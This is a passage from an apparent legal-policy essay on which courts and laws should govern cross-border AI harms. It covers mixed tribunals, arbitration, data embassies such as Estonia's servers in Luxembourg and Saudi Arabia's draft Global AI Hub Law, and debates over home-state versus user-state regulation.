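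Under the defendant rule, the trader would have to bring three cases, in American, Emirati and French courts, each applying its own country's law. No Kenyan court would hear her claim, even though the accident happened in a Kenyan market. If each court blamed a company that was not part of its case, she would get nothing, like the Japanese ticket site. If each held its own defendant liable for the whole loss, she could win $60,000 in total. If the French company wanted compensation from her for its broken drone, it would have to bring a fourth case, in a Kenyan court under Kenyan law.

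She would do better under ordinary rules on cross-border claims. A Kenyan court can allow someone to sue foreign defendants over a wrong committed in Kenya, so she could try to bring all three companies into one case under Kenyan law. The court could also hear the claim for the drone. When several wrongdoers cause the same damage, Kenyan law generally lets the victim collect the full amount from any of them and leaves them to divide it among themselves. The French company has drones and probably a bank account in Kisumu, so she could collect from it there.

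The Emirati operator would be the hardest to include, because it could argue that it did nothing in Kenya and had no customers there. If the trader had to sue each company in its home country, she would be back in three courts, though not necessarily under three laws. A French court would normally apply Kenyan law, because EU rules favor the law of the country where the damage occurred. An American court might do the same, depending on the state. An Emirati court might instead apply the law in force in Dubai, where the cooling failed.

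| Approach | Courts deciding her claim | Laws applied |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant rule | Three | Three: American, Emirati and French |
| Ordinary rules, if Kenya takes the whole case | One | One: Kenyan |
| Ordinary rules, if she sues each company at home | Three | One to three |

The companies would probably argue among themselves elsewhere, under the contracts between them. If the French company had no money in Kenya, the trader would have to ask a foreign court to enforce her judgment, which could add as many as three more proceedings.

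Several courts may also hear overlapping cases. In 2026 the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which drafts treaties on cross-border litigation, consulted the public on a draft convention about such parallel proceedings. The convention could help coordinate national courts without creating a new one.

AI disputes don't need a mixed court just to bring several defendants together, because national courts can often do that already. The trader's bigger problems are getting the companies' logs and collecting her money.

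### What already exists

Erpelding describes how private arbitration took over much of the commercial work that supporters of mixed courts had hoped to give to permanent tribunals. Many online services now include arbitration clauses in their terms, while others name a court, as DeepSeek's licence does. Either kind of clause would bind the French company, which accepted the American provider's terms, but not the trader.

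She could still benefit from arbitration if the companies agreed to it after the accident. More than 170 states, including Kenya, France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. An award might therefore be easier to collect abroad than a Kenyan judgment. But arbitration is usually private, so arbitrators, like the Shanghai merchants who settled cases by custom, could decide hundreds of AI disputes without later victims learning anything from the decisions.

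The EU's Digital Services Act created a cheaper alternative for disputes with social networks and other online platforms. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends an account, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pays most of the cost, but it can reject the decision. Someone who is not a user can also go to one of these bodies if they reported illegal content, such as a faked nude image, and the platform refused to remove it. The bodies do not award damages for injuries, and they usually cannot hear disputes about an ordinary chatbot conversation because the service does not publish it.

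English-language commercial courts in Dubai and Astana look more like the old mixed courts. Theus, replying to comments on the article, counted some international commercial courts among today's hybrids. The courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own civil and commercial law, have judges from the Emirates and several common-law countries. Kazakhstan set up a similar court for a financial centre in Astana and appointed senior English judges. Both states created these courts through their own legislation and can change or abolish them, which China could not do with the consular courts.

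| Forum | Who consents | Whom the result binds | Can the trader use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause | Company and customer | Company and customer | Only if the companies agree after the accident |
| Clause naming a court | Company and customer | Company and customer | She cannot rely on the clause, but it does not stop her suing elsewhere |
| EU out-of-court body | The user chooses it and the law makes the platform cooperate | Nobody | No |
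| Dubai financial-centre courts | The parties, unless a company is registered in the zone or the dispute has another link to it | The parties | Yes against the operator, if it is registered there |
| Astana financial-centre court | The parties, unless the dispute belongs to the zone | The parties | Only if the companies agree |

All five work better for companies or their users than for an injured outsider. The Dubai courts come closest to helping the trader, but only because the data centre happens to be in Dubai, and only if its operator is registered in the zone.

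### What a joint tribunal would need

A tribunal for AI harms would need the companies' consent before an accident, since few would give it afterwards. Kenya could require any foreign provider or deployer doing business there to consent, and to use only data-centre operators that had also consented. The trader should be free to choose between the tribunal and a Kenyan court. This would give her a practical remedy, without letting a company's contract take away the one she already had in the Kenyan court.

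The tribunal should apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, including any later changes to that law. Egypt's mixed courts instead used a common code, which let a creditor sue everyone under one law but also let foreign powers block changes to it. Kenya's parliament, for example, should be able to tighten its drone rules without permission from the United States or France.

The Mixed Arbitral Tribunals that followed the First World War are a better model for the composition of an AI tribunal than Shanghai's Mixed Court. Each had a neutral president and one member from each of two former enemy states. The 39 tribunals handled about 100,000 cases. Individuals could sue governments before them, and their decisions took direct effect in both states. However, most heard claims only from nationals of the winning side, and a government's agent could settle a citizen's case on the citizen's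 behalf. An AI tribunal should be open to victims from every member state and let each victim control their own claim. Its judges should be permanent and hear cases regardless of nationality, as in Cairo.

The tribunal's orders would have to be enforceable in the provider's home state. An American court would need to be ready to make the provider hand over its logs, and the treaty should let the trader collect an award there without arguing the case again. Without such help, the tribunal would be like the Shanghai court in 1905, which had a judgment for 92,000 taels against debtors who had left town.

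Above all, a tribunal for AI disputes would need to avoid letting foreign interests control its enforcement and extend its powers without local consent. AI companies hold the logs, can switch services off, and have the money to fund a tribunal. If they also chose its staff or decided which complaints reached it, they would have much the same hold over it as the settlement's police had over the Mixed Court. A fixed levy on all providers, collected by the member states, would be safer than voluntary funding. The treaty should list the kinds of case the tribunal could hear and require Kenya's consent before adding others.

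The treaty should also plan for a breakdown of government like the one that let the consuls take over the appointment of judges in 1911. If Kenya could not appoint its judges, a neutral body could fill the seats for a fixed period so that pending cases continue. No other state or company should be able to take over the appointments.

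## Do digital embassies bring the treaty-port arrangement back?

Some states now offer to place a data centre on their soil under another country's law. Such a centre, usually called a digital embassy or data embassy, looks like a treaty port because a foreign legal system operates inside the host country. The first digital embassy, however, gave its owner much less legal authority than that.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

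In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. The government eventually decided to keep copies of its most important records abroad, and it signed a treaty with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017. GovInsider reported that Estonia had picked ten databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents. If an invader destroyed the servers in Tallinn, officials could still check who owned a company or who was owed a pension.

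*Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), published by Luxembourg's parliament, reproduces the treaty with the government's explanation. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or police officer, may enter the rooms without permission from Estonia's representative, though Luxembourg may assume permission in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody may search the rooms or seize their contents to pay a debt. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data has the same protection as state archives. Luxembourg must guard the rooms as well as it guards its own.

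Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data to Estonia's authorised representative and no one else. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia comes for it. This clause would suit a government in exile, although the treaty does not mention invasion.

Luxembourg's government told parliament that the treaty gave no immunity to any individual, and no article puts the rooms under Estonian law. International and European Union law govern the treaty, and Luxembourg's law fills any gaps. Luxembourg therefore gave up most of its power to enforce its law inside the rooms but kept its power to make law for them. If an Estonian technician stole a colleague's phone there, Luxembourg's criminal law would apply, and the police could arrest the technician outside the rooms.

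### Is an embassy foreign soil?

Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that the data centre was "our territory, our jurisdiction." That is not true even of an ordinary embassy, and Luxembourg's government had told parliament that the data centre was not legally an embassy.

The belief that embassies are foreign soil comes from a legal fiction. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius explained ambassadors' immunity from local courts by treating ambassadors as if they were outside the country. Later writers extended the idea to ambassadors' houses, and in the nineteenth century governments had to decide whether to take it literally.

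In 1865 a Russian named Nikitschenkoff attacked a member of staff inside the Russian embassy in Paris, where he did not work himself. Russia demanded that France hand him over, arguing that the crime had happened on Russian soil. France refused, and its highest court held that French law covered the crime.

In 1896 the Chinese legation in London imprisoned Sun Yat-sen, a revolutionary who later became the Chinese Republic's first president, and planned to ship him home, where he would probably have been executed. Sun recalled that the legation's British secretary told him he was now in China. An English judge declined to order his release, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, demanded it, and the legation let Sun go after holding him for twelve days. Britain respected the legation's premises but did not accept that Chinese officials could hold a Chinese subject in London. At the time,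 British officials were jailing Britons in Shanghai under treaties that allowed it, but China had no such treaty for London.

Modern law is close to what France and Britain maintained. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, explains in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* that an embassy is subject to the host country's law, apart from certain privileges. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the police cannot enter an embassy without consent or arrest a diplomat, and the host must protect official communications. But an embassy can be liable under local law to a guest injured there. Yeong concludes that a faithful digital copy of an embassy would keep the host's officials away from the data without putting the data under foreign law. A host that wants to go further has to set aside its own law.

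### From state records to commercial AI

Bahrain's Decree 56 of 2018 lets foreign law replace Bahraini law for content that customers keep in designated data centres, and gives the foreign country's courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of data that stays under Swiss law. Bahrain wanted investment in its cloud industry, whereas Estonia had wanted protection from attack.

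Yeong sees a gap in the Bahraini model. Suppose hackers stole a Swiss clinic's patient records from a data centre in Bahrain. The clinic and the cloud company could settle compensation under their contract, but someone would also have to investigate the breach and punish any negligence. Bahrain would have withdrawn its regulators. Their Swiss counterparts might not know that anyone had chosen Swiss law, might never have agreed to enforce it in Bahrain, and would struggle to collect evidence there. If Swiss law required the clinic to keep its records in Switzerland, Bahrain could not waive that requirement.

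For commercial data, Yeong would prefer two states to agree on common standards and on how their investigators will help each other. Companies could then choose only between those two states' laws. His example is the special economic zone between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor.

Private companies now offer digital embassies too. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began offering them to other countries in January 2026. A company can supply the building and the chips, but only the United Arab Emirates can promise that its police will stay out.

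The most detailed plan is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's communications regulator, CST, opened for consultation on 14 April 2025. It is aimed at foreign governments and at "major AI and Cloud Computing companies" with customers around the world (CST, 2025). AI appears only in the draft's title, according to the law firm CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). The text refers instead to "advanced technologies", so it covers payroll databases as well as AI services.

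Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Internet Policy Review still described it as a draft in August 2026. The draft is therefore evidence of what a host is willing to offer, but not of how such a law works in practice.

### Three kinds of hub

The Saudi draft calls each protected data centre, or separate section of one, a hub. A private hub would serve one foreign government exclusively and fall under that country's law, on terms set by a treaty with Saudi Arabia, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). If Kenya used one for a copy of its land registry and a chatbot for its civil servants, Kenyan law would govern both. The treaty would presumably also send disputes about the records to Kenyan courts.

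Kenya would get more than Estonia did, because the draft promises immunities for a private hub's staff as well as its premises and data. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* explains that the treaty would set how far those immunities extend. Saudi officials could still enter the hub in an emergency such as a fire (O'Connell, *KSA*, 2025). Kenya would also have to run the hub without compromising Saudi Arabia's infrastructure or digital goals (Al Tamimi & Company, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025).

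An extended hub would let a company host services for itself or its subscribers. If a French AI company ran a chatbot from one in Saudi Arabia, French law would govern its services there. France and Saudi Arabia would need a treaty, and the company would need its own agreement with the Saudi authorities. France would have to guarantee that the company complied with the relevant laws and with international standards for security and data protection. The United States was more careful in its 1844 treaty with China, under which neither government was responsible for its own people's debts.

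The rules for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, though CMS found it unclear whether this included the immunities. The treaty would again largely determine which courts could hear a case. Outside the hub, the company would remain under Saudi law unless it had a specific exemption, so a Saudi court could try an engineer who ran over a pedestrian in Riyadh.

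A chatbot's answer is harder to place on one side of that line. Suppose a woman in Jeddah took a dangerous dose of medicine on advice that the French company's computers produced inside the hub. The company could argue that French law governed the service. She could reply that she had read the advice and taken the medicine in Jeddah, where Saudi law applied. The treaty would need to settle which law governed such cases before the service opened to Saudi users.

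A virtual hub might not need a treaty. A cloud company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would host each customer's content under the law of the country where that customer was domiciled or incorporated, if the Saudi authorities had approved that country. Brazilian law could govern a Brazilian bank's records while Portuguese law governed a Portuguese airline's records in the next rack. Each country's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content held under its law and could order the cloud company to preserve or disclose it. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders.

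This would partly close the gap that Yeong found in Bahrain, because under the draft the foreign country's authorities are expected to investigate and enforce their own law. But a Saudi statute cannot oblige Brazilian officials to do so, and without a treaty Brazil may not have promised that they will.

Saudi Arabia would also keep broad powers over virtual hubs. It could act under its own law if it "reasonably considers" that hosting the content could harm it or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. An exiled opposition party's archive might well meet that test, even if it was legal in the party's host country.

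### Hub and treaty port compared

| | Treaty ports in China | Estonia's centre in Luxembourg | Saudi draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Foreign powers, which obtained it largely through war | Estonia, with Luxembourg a willing host | The host, to attract investment |
| Who can end it | In practice, China only with the powers' consent | Either state, with 24 months' notice | The Saudi Council of Ministers, on security and similar grounds |
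| Who or what is exempt | Foreign nationals, as defendants | Rooms, equipment and data | Data and services; also premises and staff in private hubs |
| Can local people sue? | Yes, in the foreigner's consular court | Under the ordinary rules on suing a foreign state, but they cannot seize the equipment | In Saudi courts for most harm outside a hub; unclear for services run from inside it |
| Do rights spread to other states? | Yes, through most-favoured-nation clauses | No, each state needs its own treaty | Not automatically, each state needs a treaty or approval |

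The power to end the arrangement has moved from the foreign state to the host. Under the Saudi draft, the Council of Ministers could end any hub to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Private and extended hubs would then keep their privileges for as long as the treaty specified. Virtual hubs would keep theirs for 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allowed it.

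A government could probably copy its land registry to another country in 120 days. A company with a popular chatbot would have to find thousands of available chips in that time, which might be impossible. The guest therefore runs a risk that the treaty powers never faced in China, and it might accept Saudi demands to keep its hub.

Hubs also protect data and machines, mostly on their own premises, whereas consular jurisdiction protected people wherever they went in China. The staff of a private hub would be an exception if a treaty gave them full immunity from Saudi courts. They would then be in much the same position as a British merchant in treaty-port Shanghai, or a diplomat today. Luxembourg avoided this problem by not giving anyone immunity.

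It would at least be easier to find out which law applied. O'Connell notes that the Saudi authorities would keep a register of hubs and the foreign states connected to them. If the public could consult it, the woman in Jeddah would not have to guess where the company was legally based, whereas a Chinese customer of a shop with a Hong Kong charter might have had to.

Privileges might still spread through the World Trade Organization, to which Saudi Arabia and most other trading nations belong. Its agreement on services has its own most-favoured-nation clause, so if French AI companies received better terms than Indian ones, India could argue that its companies were entitled to the same. That argument could fail because the clause has exceptions, including one for security. The argument would have little force against Estonia's centre, which is a government archive and not a business.

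The most important difference is that a hub displaces only the hosting state's law. Suppose a Canadian company ran a chatbot for people in Kenya from an extended hub in Riyadh. Canadian law would replace Saudi law inside the hub, but Kenya could still apply its own law to the service because it would not have agreed otherwise. In the treaty ports, China was both the host state and the user state, so the foreigners' exemption deprived local people of their own law and courts. A hub could do the same only if the company served people in the host country and the treaty exempted those services from local law.

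Saudi Arabia could prevent this by adding one sentence to the final law that keeps services to people in the country under Saudi law and Saudi courts. It would lose little, since the draft is mainly meant to attract companies with customers elsewhere.

### Sovereignty or dependence?

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published a framework for digital embassies, written with the consultancy Bain & Company. The framework has no legal force and is meant to give governments a common starting point for negotiations. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations.

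Some of the framework's advice would fix real weaknesses. It recommends logging the host's requests for access to data and having an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the logs regularly. It says guests should be able to encrypt their data without giving anyone else the keys, and should practise moving to another site. It also suggests time-limited protection for guests in case the host needs the computers itself during a surge in demand. These measures all protect the guest from the host or from the guest's own suppliers. The framework calls for clear rules on resolving disputes, but does not explain where a person harmed by a chatbot in the hub could bring a claim.

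The lawyer Mando Rachovitsa defends the Estonian model in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa questions the common assumption that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively only on its own territory, and argues that Estonia can also do so in Luxembourg with a suitable treaty and technology. The paper describes the treaty as a special regime that gives the data centre diplomatic status. Luxembourg's government called the privileges "similar" to diplomatic ones and denied that the centre was an embassy, but the centre gets much the same protection under either description.

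Nighat Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, is much more sceptical, arguing in Internet Policy Review that digital embassies risk presenting dependence as sovereignty. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft to test the idea and on companies such as Dell EMC and Ericsson for its government cloud. Saudi Arabia's plans rest on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a country that moved its data there would still depend on American chips and software. Nighat describes Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as sellers of sovereignty who expect to earn money and influence from other countries' fears.

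The criticism is weaker for Estonia than for the AI hubs. Estonia feared losing its records in an attack, and a copy in Luxembourg helps with that no matter who made the servers. An old server can also run a land registry for years after its manufacturer stops supporting it. A government that wants to run a leading AI model needs recent chips and, if the model is closed, needs the company that owns it to keep cooperating. Kenyan law could govern all the data in a Riyadh hub, but that would not help Kenya replace a model that an American company had withdrawn. A hub under Kenyan law would not have kept Fable 5 running when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026.

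### What legal status cannot protect

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. Airports froze, a stock market shut and businesses stalled, according to Internet Policy Review. A digital embassy in one of those buildings would have been just as exposed, because the host's promise to keep its own police out does not bind an enemy.

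Other states do have some obligations. Rachovitsa examines what diplomatic law, the law of war and respect for sovereignty require of them when a foreign data centre is at risk from physical or cyber interference. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian buildings, but a data centre that serves armed forces can become a lawful target. If a hub shared a building with a military customer, a missile aimed at the customer could destroy the hub too, whatever the hub's legal status.

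The strikes increased interest in digital embassies because they showed how much a country can lose with one data centre. They are a good argument for keeping a copy of essential records abroad, but a weak one for keeping it in the Gulf. Estonia chose Luxembourg, a fellow member of the European Union and NATO more than 1,500 kilometres from Tallinn. If it lost that copy, it could carry on with the originals. A country that rented a hub because it had too few computers at home would have no replacement if it lost the hub.

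The supply of computers is also outside the host's control. A reported US plan would bar American companies from building AI data centres abroad, going further than the existing limits on who may buy or rent advanced chips. Saudi Arabia therefore cannot promise that Oracle will be allowed to build a hub in Riyadh, even though it can promise that Kenyan law will govern one. The ban would not necessarily close a hub already running, but the host might be unable to expand it or replace it after an attack.

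## Would a home-state rule be fair to the countries where the users live?

A home-state rule would spare providers much work. Suppose a company of twelve people in Tallinn sells a chatbot that teaches mathematics to children in sixty countries. Under a user-state rule, it might have to follow sixty laws, appoint dozens of representatives and track amendments in languages none of its staff can read. It would probably leave the countries where it earned least. Under a home-state rule, Estonian law would govern the service everywhere, and children in Malawi might keep a tutor that would otherwise not be worth offering there.

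Applying only one country's law to each provider would also prevent most conflicts, such as an American order to disclose chats that European law protects. The home state could usually enforce its orders, too. Washington got Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 within hours, whereas Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has struggled to collect fines under the Online Safety Act, which covers online services that people in Britain use. According to a political blog quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed since March 2025. She reportedly said four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing.

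These figures support home-state enforcement more than home-state law. If Congress allowed it, a court in California could order a Californian company to obey a British rule. Britain would then get American enforcement without giving up its own law.

### Law without a vote

Suppose Brazil banned chatbots that pose as romantic partners for children, and a provider's home state did not. Under a home-state rule, the ban would not bind that provider, even if every member of Brazil's Congress supported it. A mother in Recife who wanted the law to stop the provider would have to persuade legislators in its home state, who would weigh the cost to a local employer against harm to children whose parents cannot vote there.

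Home states would give some attention to safety, because their own citizens usually use the same chatbots. An American rule on how a chatbot responds to suicidal users would probably protect Brazilians as well. But the home state has little reason to check the chatbot's answers in Portuguese or its advice about medicines sold only in Brazil. A state that attracted providers with light regulation and had hardly any users of its own would have even less reason to check them.

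### Criddle's argument

Criddle turns the complaint about foreign law into a legal argument:

1. Two United Nations human rights treaties of 1966 give all peoples a right to self-determination. Criddle reads this as including the exclusive right to decide which laws and institutions govern them in their own territory.
2. A state that makes law for foreigners abroad, without their people's agreement, is deciding for them. Criddle considers this domination even if the law is benevolent and the state never enforces it.
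3. A state may still regulate its own nationals abroad, if it gives them full political rights. It may also apply rules that the other people has accepted by treaty or custom, such as the ban on torture.
4. Harmful effects at home are not enough to justify binding foreigners to rules their people have not accepted.
5. Many laws that reach abroad therefore violate international law.

Criddle applies this to very different governments. China has used its security law for Hong Kong against an American citizen who campaigned in Washington. The American ban on "material support" for terrorists is broad enough to cover a foreigner abroad who gives a meal to a relative in a banned group. The GDPR binds companies whose own countries have chosen weaker privacy rules. Criddle's introduction also lists the AI Act, because it constrains how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI.

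The argument therefore counts against the user-state rule. It might even support a home-state rule, although Criddle does not discuss one. Criddle accepts that a people can waive its exclusive right to govern itself, so Kenya could freely sign a treaty that put American chatbots under American law. If Kenya instead passed its own law on how American companies build chatbots, it would be imposing rules on Americans without their agreement.

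### Is a state governing foreigners when it protects its residents?

Criddle thinks a law can be extraterritorial even if the foreign company deliberately sought customers in the country that made the law. This may mean that the company had fair warning, but it does not show that the company's people have accepted the law. Anupam Chander, a scholar of internet law whom Criddle cites, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that democracy supports applying a country's law to foreign companies that serve its residents online, until its voters choose otherwise.

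*Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination*, a blog post, objects that Criddle's argument considers only one of the two peoples involved. Foreign companies that fix prices interfere with another people's economic development, and foreign hackers who disrupt an election interfere with its self-government. The post also points out that customary international law depends largely on what states do, and that many states regulate foreign conduct because of its effects. On this view, Criddle is proposing a new limit on states rather than describing an existing one.

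The objection about state practice is hard to answer, because the practice extends well beyond a few Western governments. The point about two peoples is also persuasive for AI services, because a provider that dislikes Kenyan law can withdraw from Kenya, while most Kenyans cannot leave to escape a harmful chatbot.

Still, a country's rules for foreign providers can go further than its users need. Suppose a Toronto company sells a chatbot in Portugal, and Portugal is considering three rules.

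| Portuguese rule | What the company must do | Where the rule has effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do not tell children in Portugal how to buy drugs | Block such answers for users in Portugal | Portugal |
| Document the model's training before selling it in Portugal | Keep records in Toronto | Canada, as a condition of selling in Portugal |
| Remove certain material from the model for all users | Change the model itself | Every country where the company sells it |

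Blocking the answers is ordinary protection of people in Portugal, much like a ban on dangerous toys. The duty to keep records governs work in Canada, but the company can avoid it by not selling in Portugal. Changing the model for everyone is closest to what Criddle fears, because a Portuguese decision would determine what Canadians can use.

Part of the EU's AI Act affects users outside Europe. A provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble applies this duty wherever the model was trained. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas, and American law allows it to copy a French newspaper's articles without permission. If the newspaper has validly reserved its rights under EU law, the developer must still respect that reservation to sell the model in Europe. Few developers would train a separate model for Europe,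 so people in Texas would get the model that satisfies European law.

Criddle wants user states to be able to protect themselves. They may stop dangerous goods at the border, require companies to keep residents' data in the country, or negotiate common rules. They may also insist that the home state take reasonable care to prevent serious harm abroad, as customary law requires.

For a chatbot, stopping goods at the border would presumably mean blocking the service. But the company in Toronto would probably make the same changes whether Portugal fined it for breaking a rule or blocked it for failing to meet a standard. Criddle partly concedes this, warning that access to the European market is so valuable that even import standards can become a kind of foreign rule. The EU should therefore work with affected countries to address their reasonable objections.

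### Chimni's critique and the defence of common interests

According to Criddle, the Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni sees a neocolonial agenda in states' use of extraterritorial law. Chimni discusses the old privileges in China and Japan, and also calls for a review of the harmonised rules that now govern trade, finance, investment and other subjects. If he is right, a treaty would not settle whether the rules are fair. The United States, the EU and China could draft a global AI agreement that suited their own companies, and smaller countries might sign it because they had no realistic alternative.

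Cedric Ryngaert, another scholar whom Criddle discusses, defends some unilateral laws, arguing that a state may have to act alone when international institutions fail to protect something the world has recognised as valuable. Roger O'Keefe, replying to Krisch's work on jurisdiction, argues that laws reaching abroad can serve states' shared interest in public goods as well as their separate interests. For example, if a chatbot helped people make biological weapons and its home state did nothing, another country's rules could protect everyone, including the home state's citizens.

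Criddle raises three doubts about this defence. Powerful states often legislate for foreigners after failing to persuade other governments, which suggests that their values are not universal. The benefits may also be uneven, and critics say the GDPR has kept African businesses out of much of the digital economy. Finally, China and Russia can also claim to serve the common good.

The defence works best for rules that most countries have already accepted. Criddle would allow a state to punish foreigners for child sex trafficking abroad if their country had joined the treaty against it. The same reasoning would cover AI-generated images of child abuse where a treaty prohibits them. A state would find it harder to show that humanity has agreed on a particular form for documenting training data.

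Krisch suggests making powerful regulators accountable to the weaker states they affect, while keeping effective control over multinational companies. For example, the EU might have to consult Kenya and answer its objections before adopting a rule that would shut Kenyan developers out of the European market.

### Did China consent, and would a user state?

If free consent can make a home-state rule fair, it matters how a country came to agree. China accepted consular jurisdiction in 1843, the year after Britain defeated it. It signed the treaties of 1858 just after British and French forces captured the forts guarding the river to Tientsin. The United States got its 1844 treaty without fighting a war, but Britain had defeated China only two years earlier.

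China also gained no equal privilege for its people abroad, who had to rely on local courts. In 1854 California's highest court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white defendants, and the state kept the ban for most of the next two decades. During the same period, American diplomats defended consular courts as protection from unfair Chinese justice.

Consular jurisdiction could be reciprocal. An 1871 treaty between China and Japan allowed each country's consuls to try their own nationals in the other country. The arrangement ended with the war of 1894–95. Japan won, and then obtained the privilege in China without granting it in return.

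Reciprocity would be easy to write into an AI treaty, but it might be worth little to a country whose providers have few users abroad. Suppose Kenya and the United States each let the other's providers operate under their home law. If ten million Kenyans used American chatbots and 20,000 Americans used Kenyan ones, Kenya would give up its law for 500 times as many people as the United States would.

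The question of pressure arises again in today's trade negotiations. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and two days later Canada said it would cancel the tax. That October, Malaysia promised in a trade agreement with the United States not to impose digital services taxes on American companies. In November, South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

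Such promises are arguably comparable to the treaties China signed. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it could not easily ignore a threat to that trade. Criddle doubts that weaker states freely agree to cooperate on competition law when powerful ones threaten to regulate on their own, and the same doubt applies to a threat of tariffs. A government that signs under such a threat may be doing so to protect its trade, not because its people want the agreement.

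The opposing argument is that tariff pressure is different from military force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted economic pressure to count as well, but the conference that drafted the convention condemned it only in a separate declaration. Canada also kept its courts and its power to legislate. It could bring the tax back and accept the economic consequences, whereas China risked another war if it tried foreigners in its own courts.

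The opposing argument is stronger for the trade promises made so far, because they are narrow and leave American companies subject to local courts. A country that accepted a home-state rule for AI under threat of tariffs would give up much more. Its position would be closer to China's, especially if it had no practical way to leave the treaty.

### The European home-state rule

The EU has had a home-state rule for online services since 2000, under its Electronic Commerce Directive. If a company runs an online shop from Ireland, Irish authorities supervise it, and Austria generally may not restrict it with stricter rules. Lawyers call this the country-of-origin principle. A company's home is where it actually does business from a fixed base, so owning servers in Ireland is not enough to make Ireland its home.

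In 2020, Austria required large platforms to set up procedures for handling complaints about illegal content. The Irish subsidiaries of Google, Meta and TikTok objected, and in November 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in their favour. It held that under the rule Austria could take measures against a particular service in specified circumstances, but could not impose general duties on a whole category of services from other member states.

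Three features make this rule much fairer than a home-state rule alone. The first is a shared minimum law. The directive sets common duties, such as identifying the seller and labelling advertisements, and other EU laws add protections for consumers and personal data. By the time Austria lost its case, the Digital Services Act had introduced similar complaint procedures across the Union. Austrians also elect members of the European Parliament and send a minister to the Council, so they have some say in the law that protects them.

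The exceptions are also broad. The country-of-origin rule does not cover copyright or the contractual rights of consumers, and the directive leaves out taxation, data protection and gambling. A member state can still act against a particular service to protect children, public health, security or consumers. It normally has to ask the home state to act first, and notify the European Commission, but it can move faster in an emergency.

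Finally, the member states have a common court. If Austria and Ireland disagree about who may regulate a service, neither has the last word.

A lenient home state can be a problem even among equals. The GDPR has its own version of home-state supervision, under which Ireland is the lead regulator for many American technology companies. The Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million over its privacy notices. Other countries' regulators objected, and the European board that resolves such disputes told Ireland to reconsider. The final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The EU has since given the Commission much of the supervision of the largest platforms and general-purpose AI models, partly to avoid depending on one member state.

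A treaty between Ireland and Chile on medical chatbots could copy much of this. The two countries would need common rules on dangerous advice, a right for Chile to intervene if Ireland did nothing, and a court or tribunal that both accepted. Without these, the patient in Chile would depend entirely on Irish politics and goodwill.

### American objections to foreign regulation

The United States has long objected to foreign laws that apply to what Americans do at home. In 1886 Mexico jailed an American editor, A. K. Cutting, over a libel he had published in Texas against a Mexican. Washington replied that Mexican courts had no right to try an American for an offence committed in his own country. At the time, American consuls in Shanghai were trying Americans for offences committed in China. The two positions relied on different principles, but both kept Americans out of foreign courts.

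The objections have become much broader since 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, the White House issued a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations it considered unfair. In August, the head of the Federal Trade Commission warned American companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might break American law. In December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

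4chan, an American discussion site, has refused to comply with Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes the facts from the American judge's opinion. Ofcom said 4chan had claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, with over 7 per cent of its users in Britain, and had used the British share to attract advertisers. 4chan said it had no staff, equipment or other presence outside the United States.

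In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk from illegal content. When it did not get the information, it imposed a £20,000 fine in October and daily penalties that reached £6,000. Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, reports that in March 2026 Ofcom also found that the site lacked effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. The new fines came to £520,000, including £450,000 for the missing age checks.

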